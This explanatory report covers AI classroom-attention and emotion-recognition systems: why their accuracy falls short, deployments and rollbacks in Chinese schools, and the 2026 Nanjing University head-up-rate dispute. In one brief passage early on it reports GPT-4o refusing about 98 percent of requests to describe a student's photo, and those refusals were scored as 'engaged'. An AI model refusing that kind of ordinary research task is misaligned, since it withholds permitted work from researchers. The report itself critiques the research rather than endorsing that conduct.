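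Acted behaviour makes the task easier still. Some of the Emirati system's pictures came from the stock-photo site Depositphotos, where models act bored in a way that viewers will easily recognise. Sümer and colleagues observe that most real pupils learn to hide their disengagement. The Emirati developers also enlarged their collection with mirrored and greyscale copies. If a picture went into the training set and its mirror image into the test set, the test would partly measure how well the system remembered the picture. Even so, the average accuracy was only 76 percent.

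Missing answers can also raise a score. When Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a student before rating them, it refused about 98 percent of the time because the request involved describing a person in a photograph. Their program counted each refusal as "engaged", and GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 36 percent, its best result on individual students.

### Thirty times as many pictures

Hanwang's 2,400 pictures a lesson do reduce one kind of error compared with Hikvision's 80.

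Suppose that both systems simply recorded whether a pupil's head was up, and that one pupil listened throughout the lesson but spent a quarter of it looking down to take notes. If the scans fell at random moments, the typical random error in the measured share would be:

random error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true share of time with the head up, 0.75, and n is the number of scans.

| | 80 scans | 2,400 scans |
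|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75 | 75 |
| Typical random error (points) | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Error from treating "head down" as inattention (points) | 25 | 25 |
| Combined typical error (points) | 25.5 | 25.0 |

In an example where a pupil's true score is 100, taking thirty times as many pictures reduces the random error by a factor of about five and a half, but reduces the total error by only half a point. The extra precision could do harm, because a school may trust an inaccurate score that hardly changes from lesson to lesson.

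A better proxy for attention helps more than a faster camera. Both companies' real systems label writing separately, which would remove most of the error for this pupil if the software recognised writing reliably and the school gave it full credit. However, a pupil drawing cartoons would then get the same credit.

Sampling more often cannot expose a pupil who is pretending to listen. Zhang Haopeng, the manager of Hanwang's education business, told Sixth Tone that he would respect anyone who could pretend for eight hours a day, and that the pretence might eventually become a real habit. He was hoping that pupils' behaviour would change, and conceding that the system cannot tell pretending from listening.

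### Pupils whose attention looks different

Fidgeting is a diagnostic sign of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and unusual eye contact is a diagnostic sign of autism. A detector that treats stillness and a steady gaze as attention will tend to rate pupils with these signs as inattentive even when they are listening. It may also miss pupils with the mainly inattentive form of ADHD, who can sit quietly without paying attention and might benefit most from a teacher's help.

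Little research examines how well attention detectors work for pupils with conditions such as autism. Gülen and Göktaş note that people with autism or mood disorders may have difficulty expressing emotions, which can make facial measurements inconsistent, and they suggest combining several sources of data. Whitehill and colleagues describe a student who swayed her head from side to side as if to music, although none was playing. The rater probably took this as a sign of disengagement. Software trained on such ratings would do the same, even for pupils who rock or sway to concentrate.

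Training the software on each pupil might help. When Sümer and colleagues gave their software 60 seconds of labelled footage of the pupil it was rating, its AUC rose by an average of 0.084. But an observer supplied those labels, and if the observer mistakes rocking for distraction, the extra training makes the software repeat the mistake more consistently.

An overall accuracy figure would hardly reveal that software misjudges pupils who look inattentive when they are listening. If a class of 40 had two such pupils, the software could always be wrong about both and still be 95 percent accurate. Developers would have to recruit enough of these pupils to calculate a reliable accuracy figure for them separately.

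### What would settle the matter

The test proposed earlier for emotion software, with private questions at random moments and pupils from schools new to the software, would also suit attention if researchers added a comparison of pupils who look alike. Among pupils facing the board with their eyes open, the software would have to distinguish those who say they were following from those who say they were not. If it failed, it would be detecting posture, and a school could get the same information by counting the pupils who face the board.

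A school could also set a target score in advance. If it wanted four out of five alarms to be correct and was content to catch half of all lapses, it would need a detector with an F1 of about 0.62 (2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3). Hutt and colleagues came close on recorded data with an eye tracker in front of each student, but scored 0.40 live. Detectors that used only facial video were further from the target.

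Researchers would also need to repeat the test after telling pupils that the readings would have consequences for them, to find out whether the software still worked when pupils had a reason to look attentive.

Researchers have begun small studies of ordinary lessons. Xue, Davidesco and colleagues, at Boston College, have collected data from 15 undergraduates who wore eye-tracking glasses in two regular class sessions. Their work can show which eye movements go with wandering thoughts when a live teacher is speaking. A test of a commercial camera would need hundreds of pupils in several schools, including enough with ADHD and autism, and a company willing to let outsiders publish the result.

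## School deployments from 2018 to 2022 and how they were cut back

From 2018, Chinese schools and universities put monitoring cameras and headbands into ordinary lessons without waiting for tests of that kind. Four of these installations became national controversies. Reporters often disagreed about the details, and one picture that caused an outcry was only an advertisement, according to its maker.

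### Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, 2018

Hikvision developed its classroom system with Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which unveiled it in May 2018 at a seminar on "smart campuses". According to ARTICLE 19, the organiser was the city office that buys technology for schools and trains their staff to use it. In *Pay attention at the back*, Moon described photographs of three cameras on top of the blackboard.

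A teacher surnamed Li said the company was installing the system free of charge as a trial, according to Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class*. Students knew about the cameras because a teacher had demonstrated them to the class, but Sixth Tone reported that the school never asked for their consent.

Besides showing scores on the classroom wall and ranking classes on a hallway display, the system listed the students it rated inattentive on the teacher's screen 20 minutes into a lesson. The list disappeared after three minutes. Hallway monitors also showed how many students were making "sour faces". The news site ThePaper suggested comparing the number of "happy" students in two teachers' lessons to see which teacher was more popular. One teacher at the school said they sometimes glanced at the list but had never criticised a student for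 being on it.

The launch made headlines in China and abroad, and comments on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, were uniformly hostile. Accounts of what the school did next conflict. ARTICLE 19 found one report that the school stopped using the system within the month, and others that it scaled the system back or removed it. In early 2019 the vice principal told Sixth Tone by phone that the school had updated the system, which no longer evaluated facial expressions and would mark students down only for lying on the desk. That would mean the school had not removed it, but he had turned down the reporter's request to visit, so his word is the only evidence for the change.

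The change was also smaller than it sounds. According to the administration, the original system had already treated lying on the desk as the only negative behaviour, so dropping the seven expressions left the penalty unchanged.

It is also unclear how many students the cutback affected. The school said it had tested the system on only two tenth-grade classes, but the newspaper Zhejiang Daily had reported a plan to install it in every classroom that summer. A hallway screen ranking whole classes would make little sense for only two, so the school had at least prepared for wider use.

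The school kept the behaviour scores, as well as face recognition in the canteen, at the library and on a vending machine. The vice principal also suggested that the school nurse could keep a "white list" of ill students so that the system would not penalise them for resting their heads, though this would give the system information about students' health.

### Niulanshan First Secondary School, Beijing, 2018

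In September 2018 a 16-year-old student at Niulanshan saw a classroom photograph on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, and recognised his school's uniform. A coloured rectangle surrounded each student's face, with labels such as "Focused" and "Distracted". The school had not told its 3,300 students that the camera above the blackboard was part of Hanwang's Class Care System.

The principal said the school paid nothing. The head of Hanwang's education business was a former pupil who wanted to run experiments there, and the school let him. Sixth Tone reported that elsewhere, government incentives to local education bureaus covered installation costs, although the Ministry of Education had not approved the product.

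Hanwang's manager told Sixth Tone that nobody could use the system without students' consent. A technician from the same company said that it only advised schools to ask for consent, and could do nothing if a school did not. A teacher at Niulanshan said the school would inform parents "when it's time to do so", because it wanted to avoid obstruction from reluctant students and parents.

Every couple of months, the students sat in the music room and looked at four numbered sheets on the blackboard for 15 seconds each, so that the camera could capture their faces from several angles and the system would keep working as their faces changed. Of six boys the reporter spoke to afterwards, only the one who had seen the photograph knew what the exercise was for.

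Teachers occasionally checked the weekly reports for anything abnormal. One was impressed by the system but wanted it to explain what its numbers meant. The principal thought the system was not very useful.

The photograph spread under a hashtag meaning "thank God I graduated already", which drew more than 23 million views. Sixth Tone reported no change at the school. When its reporter visited early in 2019, months after the photograph appeared, a Hanwang technician was there collecting a new set of faces. The only interruption the company described was at another pilot school, Chifeng No. 4 Middle School in Inner Mongolia, where students unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams.

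Hanwang's manager planned to expand from seven schools to 100 by the end of 2019. That October, Wang and colleagues reported that the company had put cameras in hundreds of classrooms. This does not necessarily mean it had grown rapidly, because the original seven schools had about 31,300 students, enough to fill more than 600 classrooms of 50.

### Xiaoshun Central Primary School, Jinhua, 2018–2019

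Wang and colleagues reported in The Wall Street Journal that Xiaoshun, a school in the same province as Hangzhou, began its trial of BrainCo's headbands in December 2018. Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students* put the start in September but also mentioned that the Journal's reporters had visited in May, so December is more likely.

Sixth Tone and Quartz both drew on the Beijing News but differed on who donated the headbands. Sixth Tone said the donor was a former pupil of the school who had invested in BrainCo, while Quartz said BrainCo itself had given the school 50 of them. Either donor would profit if headbands became popular in schools. Local officials said that the pupils wore the headbands willingly, and both the officials and BrainCo's founder, Han Bicheng, said that parents had consented.

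Lessons opened with two minutes of meditation, followed by a rocket race on a screen at the front of the room. Each child's rocket slowed when their attention score fell. The children kept the headbands on during the lesson, and the school sometimes sent parents reports on their child's concentration.

After the protest, a BrainCo spokesperson told the Beijing News that pupils trained once or twice a week for half an hour at most, and that during lessons teachers could see only the class average. This account is hard to reconcile with a race between individual children or with reports to individual parents.

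The school said in June 2019 that the headbands had improved efficiency and concentration. One teacher told the Journal that her pupils answered questions more loudly. Her class moved up two places in the test rankings for its year after half a semester, though a single class can move that much for many reasons, including chance.

Pictures of children wearing the headbands had already caused unease in April. The Journal published its article in late October, and on 31 October local education officials announced that the school would suspend use of the headbands because of concerns people had raised online. By the following evening, a related Weibo hashtag had more than 220 million views.

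Zhuang reports in *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils' concentration levels* that BrainCo said people had misinterpreted the Journal's article. The company insisted that the product was meant to improve concentration, not to monitor children's brain waves. It kept selling the headband, which Quartz found on Chinese shopping sites for 3,200 to 14,000 yuan (about $450 to $2,000). Han said the company would focus on home use. Teachers and classmates would then no longer see the readings, but a child might find it no easier to refuse a parent than a teacher.

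The suspension covered very few of the company's devices. Han said that only two Chinese schools had used them. If the other school also had about 50, the two schools had around 100 of the more than 20,000 headbands that BrainCo had shipped to China by October 2019, or half a percent. The rest were not necessarily used. *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019) reported Han's own figures of thousands sold in China and sales in 15 countries, including the United States, Spain, Mexico and Brazil. BrainCo also planned to extend its American pilot projects to ten schools by the end of 2019. These sales figures and plans do not show that any class in those countries wore the headbands.

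### China Pharmaceutical University, Nanjing, 2019

Shortly before the autumn 2019 semester, China Pharmaceutical University announced on its website that it was among the first Chinese universities to use face recognition to check class attendance. It had equipped two classrooms as a pilot and had also installed face recognition at the campus gates, dormitory entrances, library and laboratory buildings. ARTICLE 19 identified the camera as a model made by Megvii, a Beijing company best known for its Face++ software.

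Neither *Classroom cams raise debate at university* (Zhang, 2019) nor the South China Morning Post reported who had paid. The university is in Jiangsu province, whose education department called in 2018 for more classrooms that could collect data on behaviour and planned to subsidise them, so the money may have been public.

The university was open about the system but did not ask students' permission. Cameras captured their faces "without their cooperation", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese university says new classroom facial recognition system will improve attendance*. Xu Jianzhen, the director of the university's library and information centre, said the university had consulted the police and taken legal advice, and that classrooms were public places where cameras did not infringe privacy. He said it would seek the views of teaching staff before extending the system, but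 did not mention consulting students.

The system was mainly meant to stop students from skipping lectures, leaving early or paying someone else to attend. It also recorded how often and for how long students lowered their heads, and whether they were dozing, using a phone or reading another book. Xu presented these functions as a way to encourage study. When ThePaper asked him about the complaints, he replied, "Are you a student?"

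Critics on Weibo asked who had built the system and where the data would go. Chu Zhaohui, a researcher at China's National Institute of Education Sciences, shared the worry that students would fake attention, and said teachers might perform worse under the same cameras. In early September the education ministry urged schools to be careful with face recognition, as Yicai Global's *Chinese Ministry Recommends Caution After Facial Recognition Enters Classrooms* reported.

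The pilot was still running about two weeks after the ministry's warning. On 20 September, China Daily's *Facial recognition helps increase student attendance rate* (2019) described the system as in use and praised its accuracy. It reported that the system counted how often students raised and lowered their heads, the same measure that caused a dispute at Nanjing University, in the same city, seven years later.

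### The picture that Megvii called a demonstration

In the same weeks, a second image of a monitored classroom went viral. It came from an event where Megvii was showing software that analysed teenagers' behaviour, according to *AI Startup Megvii Gets Knuckles Rapped over Class Monitoring Demo* (Zhao, 2019). The company had filed to sell shares in Hong Kong a week earlier. Megvii replied on Weibo that the picture showed a product demonstration and that its education products were for campus safety, and it switched off comments under the post.

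Megvii was probably right that the picture was a "concept demonstration", but its reply did not mention the university in Nanjing where a Megvii camera was monitoring real students. Legal Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported the two stories together in October 2019 and quoted the company's explanation right after describing the university's pilot, so readers could easily have concluded that the pilot was a concept too.

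A report about a primary school in Shanghai is harder to judge. ThePaper reported in August 2019 that the school used AI to monitor whether pupils paid attention in class and greeted their teachers. *School software sparks privacy worries* (Cao, Zhao and Xu, 2019) says that the school called the story false and that the report disappeared from ThePaper's site. *Primary school denies using AI to monitor students* (Global Times, 2019) quotes a teacher there as saying that the school used AI only for security, teaching materials and aerobics lessons.

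Two months later, Legal Daily still described an unnamed primary school that used the same system as the university to detect pupils smiling, greeting teachers, picking up litter, running and fighting. This may well have been the school in Shanghai. If so, either the newspaper repeated a false story or the school had denied a true one. Neither the school nor ThePaper published anything that would show which.

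### Products that drew less protest

ARTICLE 19 listed eleven companies that offered emotion recognition for education in China, including Hikvision and Hanwang, described above. The other nine sold to kindergartens, schools and tutoring businesses with much less publicity.

| Company | Setting | What the product was said to read |
|---|---|---|
| Taigusys Computing | Classrooms | Seven emotions and seven actions, including using a phone |
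| New Oriental | Classrooms with a remote teacher | Attention and states such as happy, sad and angry |
| Lenovo | Classrooms | Speech, gestures and facial emotion |
| Meezao | Preschools | Expression and eye movements |
| VTron, with Baidu and Megvii | Preschools | Faces, emotions and voices |
| EF Children's English, with Tencent | Language lessons, in person and online | Images, emotions and voices |
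| TAL ("Magic Mirror") | Online lessons | Concentration, doubt, happiness and closed eyes |
| Haifeng Education ("Cape of Good Hope") | Online lessons | Eye movements, expression, tone of voice and dialogue |
| VIPKID | Online lessons | Expressions of both pupils and teachers |

Most of these descriptions come from the companies themselves, and some advertised features may never have been used in lessons. Lenovo had sold education technology in at least a dozen provinces, but customers could buy it without the emotion module, so nobody outside the company knows how many schools used that module. New Oriental set up more than 600 "AI Dual Teacher" classrooms across 30 cities and advertised an attention-tracking "smart eye" as part of the package. If only a tenth of those classrooms used the "smart eye", that would be about 60, compared with two at China Pharmaceutical University.

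Some vendors marketed the systems as tools for safety rather than learning. Meezao's software scanned each preschooler's face over 1,000 times a day. Its founder said a 2017 abuse scandal at a Beijing kindergarten had convinced him that emotion data could reveal hidden dangers. He described a trial in which the software detected fear when an athletic male stranger walked into the room, though the children's teacher could presumably have noticed this without the software. Taigusys, which also sold monitoring systems to prisons, gave teachers "problem student warnings" tagged with emotions such as sadness and fear.

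Parents' objections may have changed the advertising more than the products. ARTICLE 19 cites a blog post claiming that parents disliked the monitoring and that some companies then removed phrases such as "emotion recognition" and "magic mirror" from their marketing. A blog post is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, these systems became harder to identify just as opposition to them grew.

When schools closed during the pandemic, monitoring extended into pupils' homes. Global Voices' *China* (2022) described a smart pen that let schools check whether children were taking notes and doing classwork during online lessons.

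Companies also still sell cameras for classrooms. Puxiang's *Hong Ho Chi Tong* (2025) describes a four-camera device meant to capture each student's expressions and actions in real time. This product description is evidence of what schools can buy, but not of what they use.

### Outside mainland China

Some well-known systems were never used routinely in schools. Huamin Qu's expression-charting system in Hong Kong was a research prototype, and Qu warned IEEE Spectrum that disclosing an individual's emotions could harm students. In mainland China, Wei Xiaoyong, a computer scientist at Sichuan University, had experimented with reading his students' faces since 2016. He told Sixth Tone in 2018 that the technology was not very accurate for a single student, but that he found it useful for gauging a whole class.

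Find Solution AI, a Hong Kong start-up, made a learning program called 4 Little Trees that read pupils' expressions through the cameras on their own devices while they worked at home. The company's founder, Viola Lam, said in early 2021 that 83 Hong Kong schools were using it, up from 34 a year earlier. These are the seller's own figures, but they suggest that the pandemic helped the business, since schools could add emotion recognition to online lessons without installing cameras.

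In the best-known Western case, the American company Classroom Technologies announced a partnership with the chipmaker Intel on 23 March 2022, according to Inverse's *Intel's classroom AI scans student faces for boredom and frustration*. Classroom Technologies makes Class, which adds teaching tools to the video service Zoom. Intel had built software that used a student's face and information about the on-screen task to detect boredom, distraction or confusion.

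Protocol's *Intel thinks its AI knows what students think and feel in class* (2022) made the plan to combine Intel's software with Class widely known. Classroom Technologies was not paying Intel. Its chief executive expected to try the software with a college that already used Class, but did not yet know how the two products would fit together. No college had been chosen, so there were no students to inform. Intel had already tested an earlier version in physical classrooms, where some teachers found it useful.

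Psychologists had labelled the videos used to train Intel's software, and the developers kept a label when at least two of three psychologists agreed on it. This is a loose filter, because at least two of three people choosing at random among three states would agree 78 percent of the time (in 21 of the 27 possible combinations). An Intel researcher said that the team had assessed how far teachers could trust the software and how useful it was to them, not whether it matched students' actual emotions.

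Angela Dancey, who teaches English at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Protocol that she would reject the software if her university offered it and would think twice about working there if it were compulsory. Four days after the article appeared, Intel added a statement calling the project a research proof of concept, with "no near-term plans to productize the technology". Tom's Hardware's *Intel Develops Controversial AI to Detect Emotional States of Students* nevertheless reported, citing Protocol, that Class was already distributing the feature, although Protocol had described only a plan to test it. Intel had no deployment to cut back. Protest may have discouraged one, but it is unclear from Intel's statement whether the company had ever intended to sell the software soon.

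### What stopped and what continued

| Case | Known scale | Who paid | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou No. 11 (Hikvision) | Two classes, by the school's account | Hikvision, by a teacher's account | Reading expressions, by the vice principal's account | Behaviour scores, and face recognition around the campus |
| Niulanshan (Hanwang) | A school of 3,300 students | Hanwang | Nothing reported | The cameras and the collection of faces |
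| Xiaoshun (BrainCo) | About 50 headbands | BrainCo, or a former pupil who had invested in it | Use at this school | Sales to families and abroad |
| China Pharmaceutical University (Megvii) | Two classrooms | Not reported | Nothing reported by 20 September 2019 | Classroom monitoring, and face recognition around the campus |
| Intel and Class | No live online lessons | Intel was not charging Class | Nothing to stop | Research |

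Protests usually ended one feature or use at one site, but not the wider programme. In Hangzhou the school dropped the facial-expression feature, and in Jinhua officials suspended the headbands at one primary school. The Jinhua officials acted because of online complaints and made no finding about whether the headbands measured attention, whether parents had properly consented or whether pupils learned more. Another school offered free headbands the following week therefore had no ruling to go by. Schools that had received their systems free could also give up a feature without admitting that they had wasted public money.

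These cases are a poor sample because almost all of them became known by causing outrage. A leaked photograph exposed Niulanshan and a foreign newspaper drew attention to Xiaoshun, while Hangzhou No. 11 and the university in Nanjing publicised their own systems. A school that avoided publicity would not appear in the table. The chief executive of iBingo, whose robots took attendance and analysed children's behaviour in nearly 4,000 Chinese kindergartens, told Wang and colleagues that about 30 percent of the kindergartens, or roughly 1,200, had not told parents about the analysis, so those parents could not protest.

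The sample also leaves out schools that lost interest or never began. Niulanshan's principal had little use for his cameras, and other head teachers may have switched theirs off without press coverage. To protect children's privacy, Shenzhen's education bureau decided against online video surveillance of kindergarten classrooms. ARTICLE 19 mentions that decision in a single sentence and describes it as an exception.

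## The head-up rate in Chinese universities and the 2026 dispute at Nanjing

The head-up rate (*taitoulü*) is the share of students in a room whose heads are raised. Other universities took up the measure after China Pharmaceutical University's pilot in 2019, and people mocked it online in 2025. It became the subject of a national argument in November 2026, after a screenshot from Nanjing University spread on social media.

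### Counting by eye

The inspectors who counted raised heads before the cameras arrived walked in unannounced and estimated the share on the spot.

China Newsweek reported that Wuhan University's School of Urban Design wrote the head-up rate into its rules. Attendance and the head-up rate together make up 30 percent of the school's evaluation of classroom teaching, leaving aside major teaching achievements. Teachers who rank in the university's bottom ten twice in a row may not lead a course the following semester.

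The magazine did not report how the school divides the 30 percent. If each measure counted for half and points rose in proportion, a lecturer with 50 percent of heads up would score 6 points out of 100 lower than one with 90 percent (0.15 × 40). Among teachers with otherwise similar scores, that gap could decide who ranks in the last ten.

The lecturer in Henan whose faculty posts low counts in a group chat told the magazine that the inspections were mainly meant to prepare for the national evaluation of university teaching, when outside experts may walk into any class. If the university's own leaders find a low count, they issue a formal criticism.

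### The three rates

The automated version usually reports "three rates": attendance, head-up and front-row seating (the share of front seats filled). Some universities add a fourth for interaction between teacher and students.

China Newsweek reported that Jiangnan University, Shenyang Institute of Technology and Ningxia Institute of Science and Technology use AI inspection or teaching analysis. He Tao, the Yicai commentator, added Heilongjiang, Wenzhou and Northeast Forestry universities. He also quoted one university's claim that attendance had risen 16 percent and students' attention 14 percent after its system went live. He did not say how the university measured attention. If it used the head-up rate, the 14 percent rise shows only that more students looked up once cameras were counting them.

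Guangming Daily, a national newspaper run by the Communist Party, asked universities in November 2026 why they had installed such systems. Some wanted comparable figures for managing teaching, some were collecting data for the national evaluation, and others hoped to spot problem classes early. A few systems rank a university's faculties against each other. Many of the readings are about the lecturer. Systems can flag a teacher who arrives late or takes a phone call, and can record posture, use of slides and how often the teacher interacts with students. Some generate a report suggesting improvements.

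Gao Ming, of Liaoning University, told the newspaper that the practice had spread beyond a few pilots but was far from standard. Xu Gaoming, of Changzhou University, said many universities had a system but no rules on who could use the data or for what. Li Mingliang, of Tianjin Foreign Studies University, said quite a few had followed the fashion, built a system in a hurry and then hardly used it. Counting the universities that own the software therefore overstates how many act on its data.

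### What Nanjing University bought

In 2026 Nanjing University, one of China's most selective, awarded a contract of about 31.52 million yuan to re-equip its Xianlin campus, including 113 public classrooms. The contractors finished the work that summer. The university wanted better sound and video, live streaming, teaching across campuses and recordings that students could rewatch.

The tender's technical requirements use the word "face" eight times and "head-up rate" three times, according to Time Weekly's *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (2026). They include face recognition, a database of facial features, and liveness detection, which checks that a camera is filming a living person and not a photograph. China Digital Times wrote that the system could reportedly also track whether instructors were standing, sitting or walking around, and flag "sensitive words" in class discussion.

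Most of this added little to the price. The contract included 115 media computers with built-in software for face detection, face recognition and head-up calculation, at 7,000 yuan each:

115 × 7,000 = 805,000 yuan, or about 2.6 percent of the contract

Several other items also supported face detection or recognition, so those functions cost more in total, though the computers are also used for ordinary work. A university that wants to stream lectures can now get the means to monitor students almost as an add-on.

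### The notices and the screenshot

Shortly before the dispute, students learned from a notice that the university would use the new system to record attendance in certain teachers' courses for a week. A screenshot then circulated, showing a lecture hall from several cameras above a row of statistics that included late arrivals and the head-up rate. One teacher warned a class group chat that the attendance data would directly affect regular marks, the part of a grade that students earn during the semester. In serious cases, the teacher added, students might lose the right to sit the exam. (ThePaper quoted the threat slightly differently, as cancelling the exam result.)

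Students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent. They worried that the university and a technology company might hold their facial data, and some said that counting raised heads made them uncomfortable even if the software did not identify anyone.

Early on 4 November, ThePaper published a commentary by Shen Bin, who wrote that students who sat up straight to earn marks would betray the sincerity that the university's motto calls for. Shen asked the university to say whether it counted raised heads and whether the data affected grades. The university answered later that morning.

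### The university's answer

In its statement of 4 November, the university said mid-term teaching inspections were routine and it had planned a trial of automatic attendance counts to support teaching reform. It denied online reports that teachers had said the inspection came from higher authorities and had linked attendance to marks. It said the system did not collect faces or other biometric data in teaching, or carry out face recognition, "without authorisation". The university said it had also stopped counting raised heads because students were learning in more varied ways in class. It said the picture of the classroom was a personal screenshot from online supervision at its Suzhou campus in May.

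The denial about marks is consistent with the teacher's warning if the teacher misunderstood the policy. An attendance rate is also a poor basis for punishing students, since it shows how many are missing but not which ones. To deduct marks, a lecturer would have to call the roll or use facial recognition software. But the university did not say that lecturers were forbidden to use its data in marking.

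The university qualified its denial about collecting faces by referring to authorisation, but did not say whose. If it meant each student's, the system would not collect the face of anyone who had not agreed. If it meant a university office's, an administrator could switch on recognition without asking students. Several news outlets, including The Beijing News and Beijing Youth Daily, then dropped the qualification and reported that the system did not collect faces.

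The tender does not prove that the university ever used face recognition, because a buyer may never switch on a function it has paid for. Time Weekly thought the university looked bad either way. If it never meant to use the functions, it had wasted money on them, and if it was only holding off, no published document showed who could decide to turn them on.

The head-up rate is different because the university's own wording implies that the system had been calculating it. Wu Shuangjian, a commentator for Jimu News, asked whether the university's phrase "no longer" meant that the system had been counting until then. The screenshot's origin does not help the university much either. If someone at the Suzhou campus captured it in May, a supervision system there was calculating head-up rates before contractors had finished the Xianlin classrooms.

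Two days later, The Beijing News reported, the government-backed National Education Rumour-Refuting Platform sided with the university. It listed the Nanjing screenshot as an example of old pictures passed off as new, and said that people online often mistook options in a tender for functions in use. That caution is fair for face recognition, but it is a weak defence of the head-up count, which the university said it had stopped. The platform also called students' worries reasonable, and advised universities to explain beforehand what a system can do, where the data goes, whether it involves biometrics and whether there is an alternative.

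### What the screenshot's numbers mean

The screenshot listed 159 expected students, 95 present and 70 late, with an attendance rate of 59.75 percent and a head-up rate of 92.63 percent. It did not show how many heads were up, but only one whole number out of 95 gives that percentage:

attendance rate = 95 / 159 = 59.75%

head-up rate = 88 / 95 = 92.63%

raised heads as a share of expected students = 88 / 159 ≈ 55%

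The software therefore measured the head-up rate only among the students who came and left out the 64 who did not. Barely more than half of the expected students were present with their heads up, even though the software's rate was 93 percent.

This way of counting can also reward low attendance. Suppose the 64 missing students had turned up and half of them had looked at the lecturer. The number of raised heads would have risen from 88 to 120, but the head-up rate would have fallen to about 75 percent. A lecturer judged on that rate alone would do better if bored students stayed away. Reporting attendance beside the rate exposes the problem, but a university that combines the two in one score still has to decide how much weight to give each.

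The figure for lateness is odd. At least some of the 70 late students must be among the 95 present, because otherwise the two groups together would outnumber the class. If all 70 were among the 95, only 25 people were in the room when the lecture began. Software could produce such a figure without recognising anyone, by counting 25 people at the bell and 95 later. A wrongly entered starting time could also produce it.

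The camera's view is another reason for caution. Most of the students sat towards the middle and back of the hall, the first few rows were empty, and many students had computers open. Xu Gaoming told Guangming Daily that students in the back rows occupy too few pixels of a wide-angle image for accurate readings, and that commercial software can hardly tell whether someone is looking at the blackboard or the clock.

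The newspaper also cited a secondhand account of one university's test, in which the head-up rate was wrong about 12 percent of the time, mostly because the software treated note-taking as inattention. Twelve percent of 95 students is about 11, more than the seven whose heads were down in the screenshot. Better cameras would not fix that error, just as extra pictures did not fix it for the note-taking pupil in the earlier example.

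### Teachers on both sides

The teachers who spoke to China Newsweek, under changed names, did not deny there was a problem. Liu Han, a philosophy lecturer, said that students kept playing games and watching dramas even when he walked among them, and that he had seen doctoral students do the same on tablets at one of the country's leading universities. When he was a student himself, only three people in a class of 40 came one day because it was snowing. The teacher wept with anger and still lost performance pay. Lu Min, who teaches psychology in Henan, borrowed formats from variety shows to hold her students' interest, but found that they looked up when she discussed friendship and romance and not when she turned to theory.

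Liu also had an experience that supports automatic attendance counts. A month before the interview, an electronic sign-in showed three students absent from his class, but an inspector who called the roll found ten missing. The inspector suggested checking names at the beginning, middle and end of each class, but Liu had no time to do this with 50 to 100 students in a course. A camera that only counted people could have revealed the other seven absences with little disruption to the lesson.

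He was not worried about his own head-up rate, however, which he put at about 10 percent, because the teacher his classmates had liked best had done no better. His university's system can alert staff that someone is holding a phone sideways to play a game, but a teacher still has to walk over and check. The system cannot detect whether a student with a laptop is taking notes.

Zhang Yang, the associate professor in Shaanxi whose university does not use its data to decide marks or pay, had taught in China and abroad, and said that students who sat at the front or spoke up often did not necessarily get good grades. He wanted universities to reward teaching properly. Colleagues had advised him not to put too much effort into it, although he had won his university's top teaching prize. Several teachers mentioned another obstacle, which is that students rate their lecturers at the end of term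 and may give lower ratings to those who make them put their phones away. A university that grades lecturers on both raised heads and student ratings therefore penalizes them for the discipline it asks them to enforce.

### Criticism in the official press

Newspapers and websites under state or Party control criticised the measure freely, though most supported smart classrooms in general. They complained that universities had chosen the easiest use of the equipment.

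Xiong Bingqi argued in Beijing Youth Daily that smart classrooms should improve teaching and assessment, which requires lecturers to redesign their courses. Counting raised heads requires no such redesign and suits managers who want to look strict. He also pointed out that no clear rules covered who may collect data on students' expressions and movements, who may use it or how long a university may keep it. He added that constant recording could make lecturers less willing to experiment.

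Ma Xiaolong wrote in The Beijing News that universities were starting to treat adults like secondary-school pupils. He cited a 2025 magazine report in which students were told to keep their heads up whatever happened, because a camera was filming. In his view, universities often follow the procurement rules when they buy such systems but do not consult staff and students.

Liu Hong, a university teacher writing in Wenhui Daily, a Shanghai newspaper, was more sympathetic to the managers. She argued that adult students still have obligations in class and that a university is entitled to know when most of a room has stopped paying attention. But a low figure should lead someone to find out what was happening at that moment. Using the figure to grade a teacher or a student requires much stronger evidence that it measures learning.

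### What Nanjing dropped, and what went on

Nanjing University said it had given up one statistic, the head-up count, but published no end date for it. The university did not cancel the attendance trial or say that it would remove the software from the classrooms. Similarly, the Hangzhou school reportedly stopped reading expressions but kept its cameras.

Caixin's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026) reported the day after the statement that several universities had already introduced systems that record the head-up rate. In a later Guangming Daily article, published on 25 November, experts still described such counts as current practice but disagreed about how much weight universities gave them. Li Mingliang said that a few universities were trying to tie the data to students' marks or staff appraisal but had not yet put this into practice. Gao Ming said that some already gave attendance and head-up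 rates considerable weight in deciding who may lead a course, and that individual universities counted them in teachers' appraisals. Xu Gaoming thought that most still used the figures only for reference.

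## What monitored students experienced

The disputes over these systems were largely about how monitoring affects students, but hardly anyone has measured those effects. The direct evidence is a few interviews by journalists, most of them by one reporter. There seems to be no controlled study of students' anxiety, behaviour or willingness to speak in lessons where such a system was running. The better-designed research covers supervised exams and software that tracks what pupils do online, and applying it to lessons takes some guesswork.

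### What students told reporters

The fullest accounts come from Hangzhou No. 11, where students knew about the cameras and a screen displayed their scores. One student told Sixth Tone that the system had "totally crushed" his classmates. He said they did not dare nap or even yawn, and spent lessons concentrating on staying awake. Everyone then slept on their desks during breaks instead of leaving the room. Another student felt shocked and scared when a teacher demonstrated the system, and said the camera could magnify the characters in her notebook. Moon reported that a pupil no longer dared to let his mind wander.

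The China Project's *No sleeping in class* reported a claim by the Chinese portal Sina that students at the school had become more focused. Both accounts could be true, since students who are afraid to yawn will look more focused.

Most students at Niulanshan did not know that software was scoring them. The boy who had recognised his school's uniform online feared that his score would one day decide whether he got into his dream university. When he explained to his friends what the camera did, one wanted to smash it, and another hushed him in case it had caught the remark.

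Just before that conversation, the reporter had watched their biology lesson through the back window. Most students were listening, some were gazing out of the window, and three were napping behind stacks of books. These students did not know about the scoring, whereas the students in Hangzhou, who did, slept during breaks. The two schools differ in many other ways, but this is what one would expect if knowing about the score changes behaviour more than the camera does.

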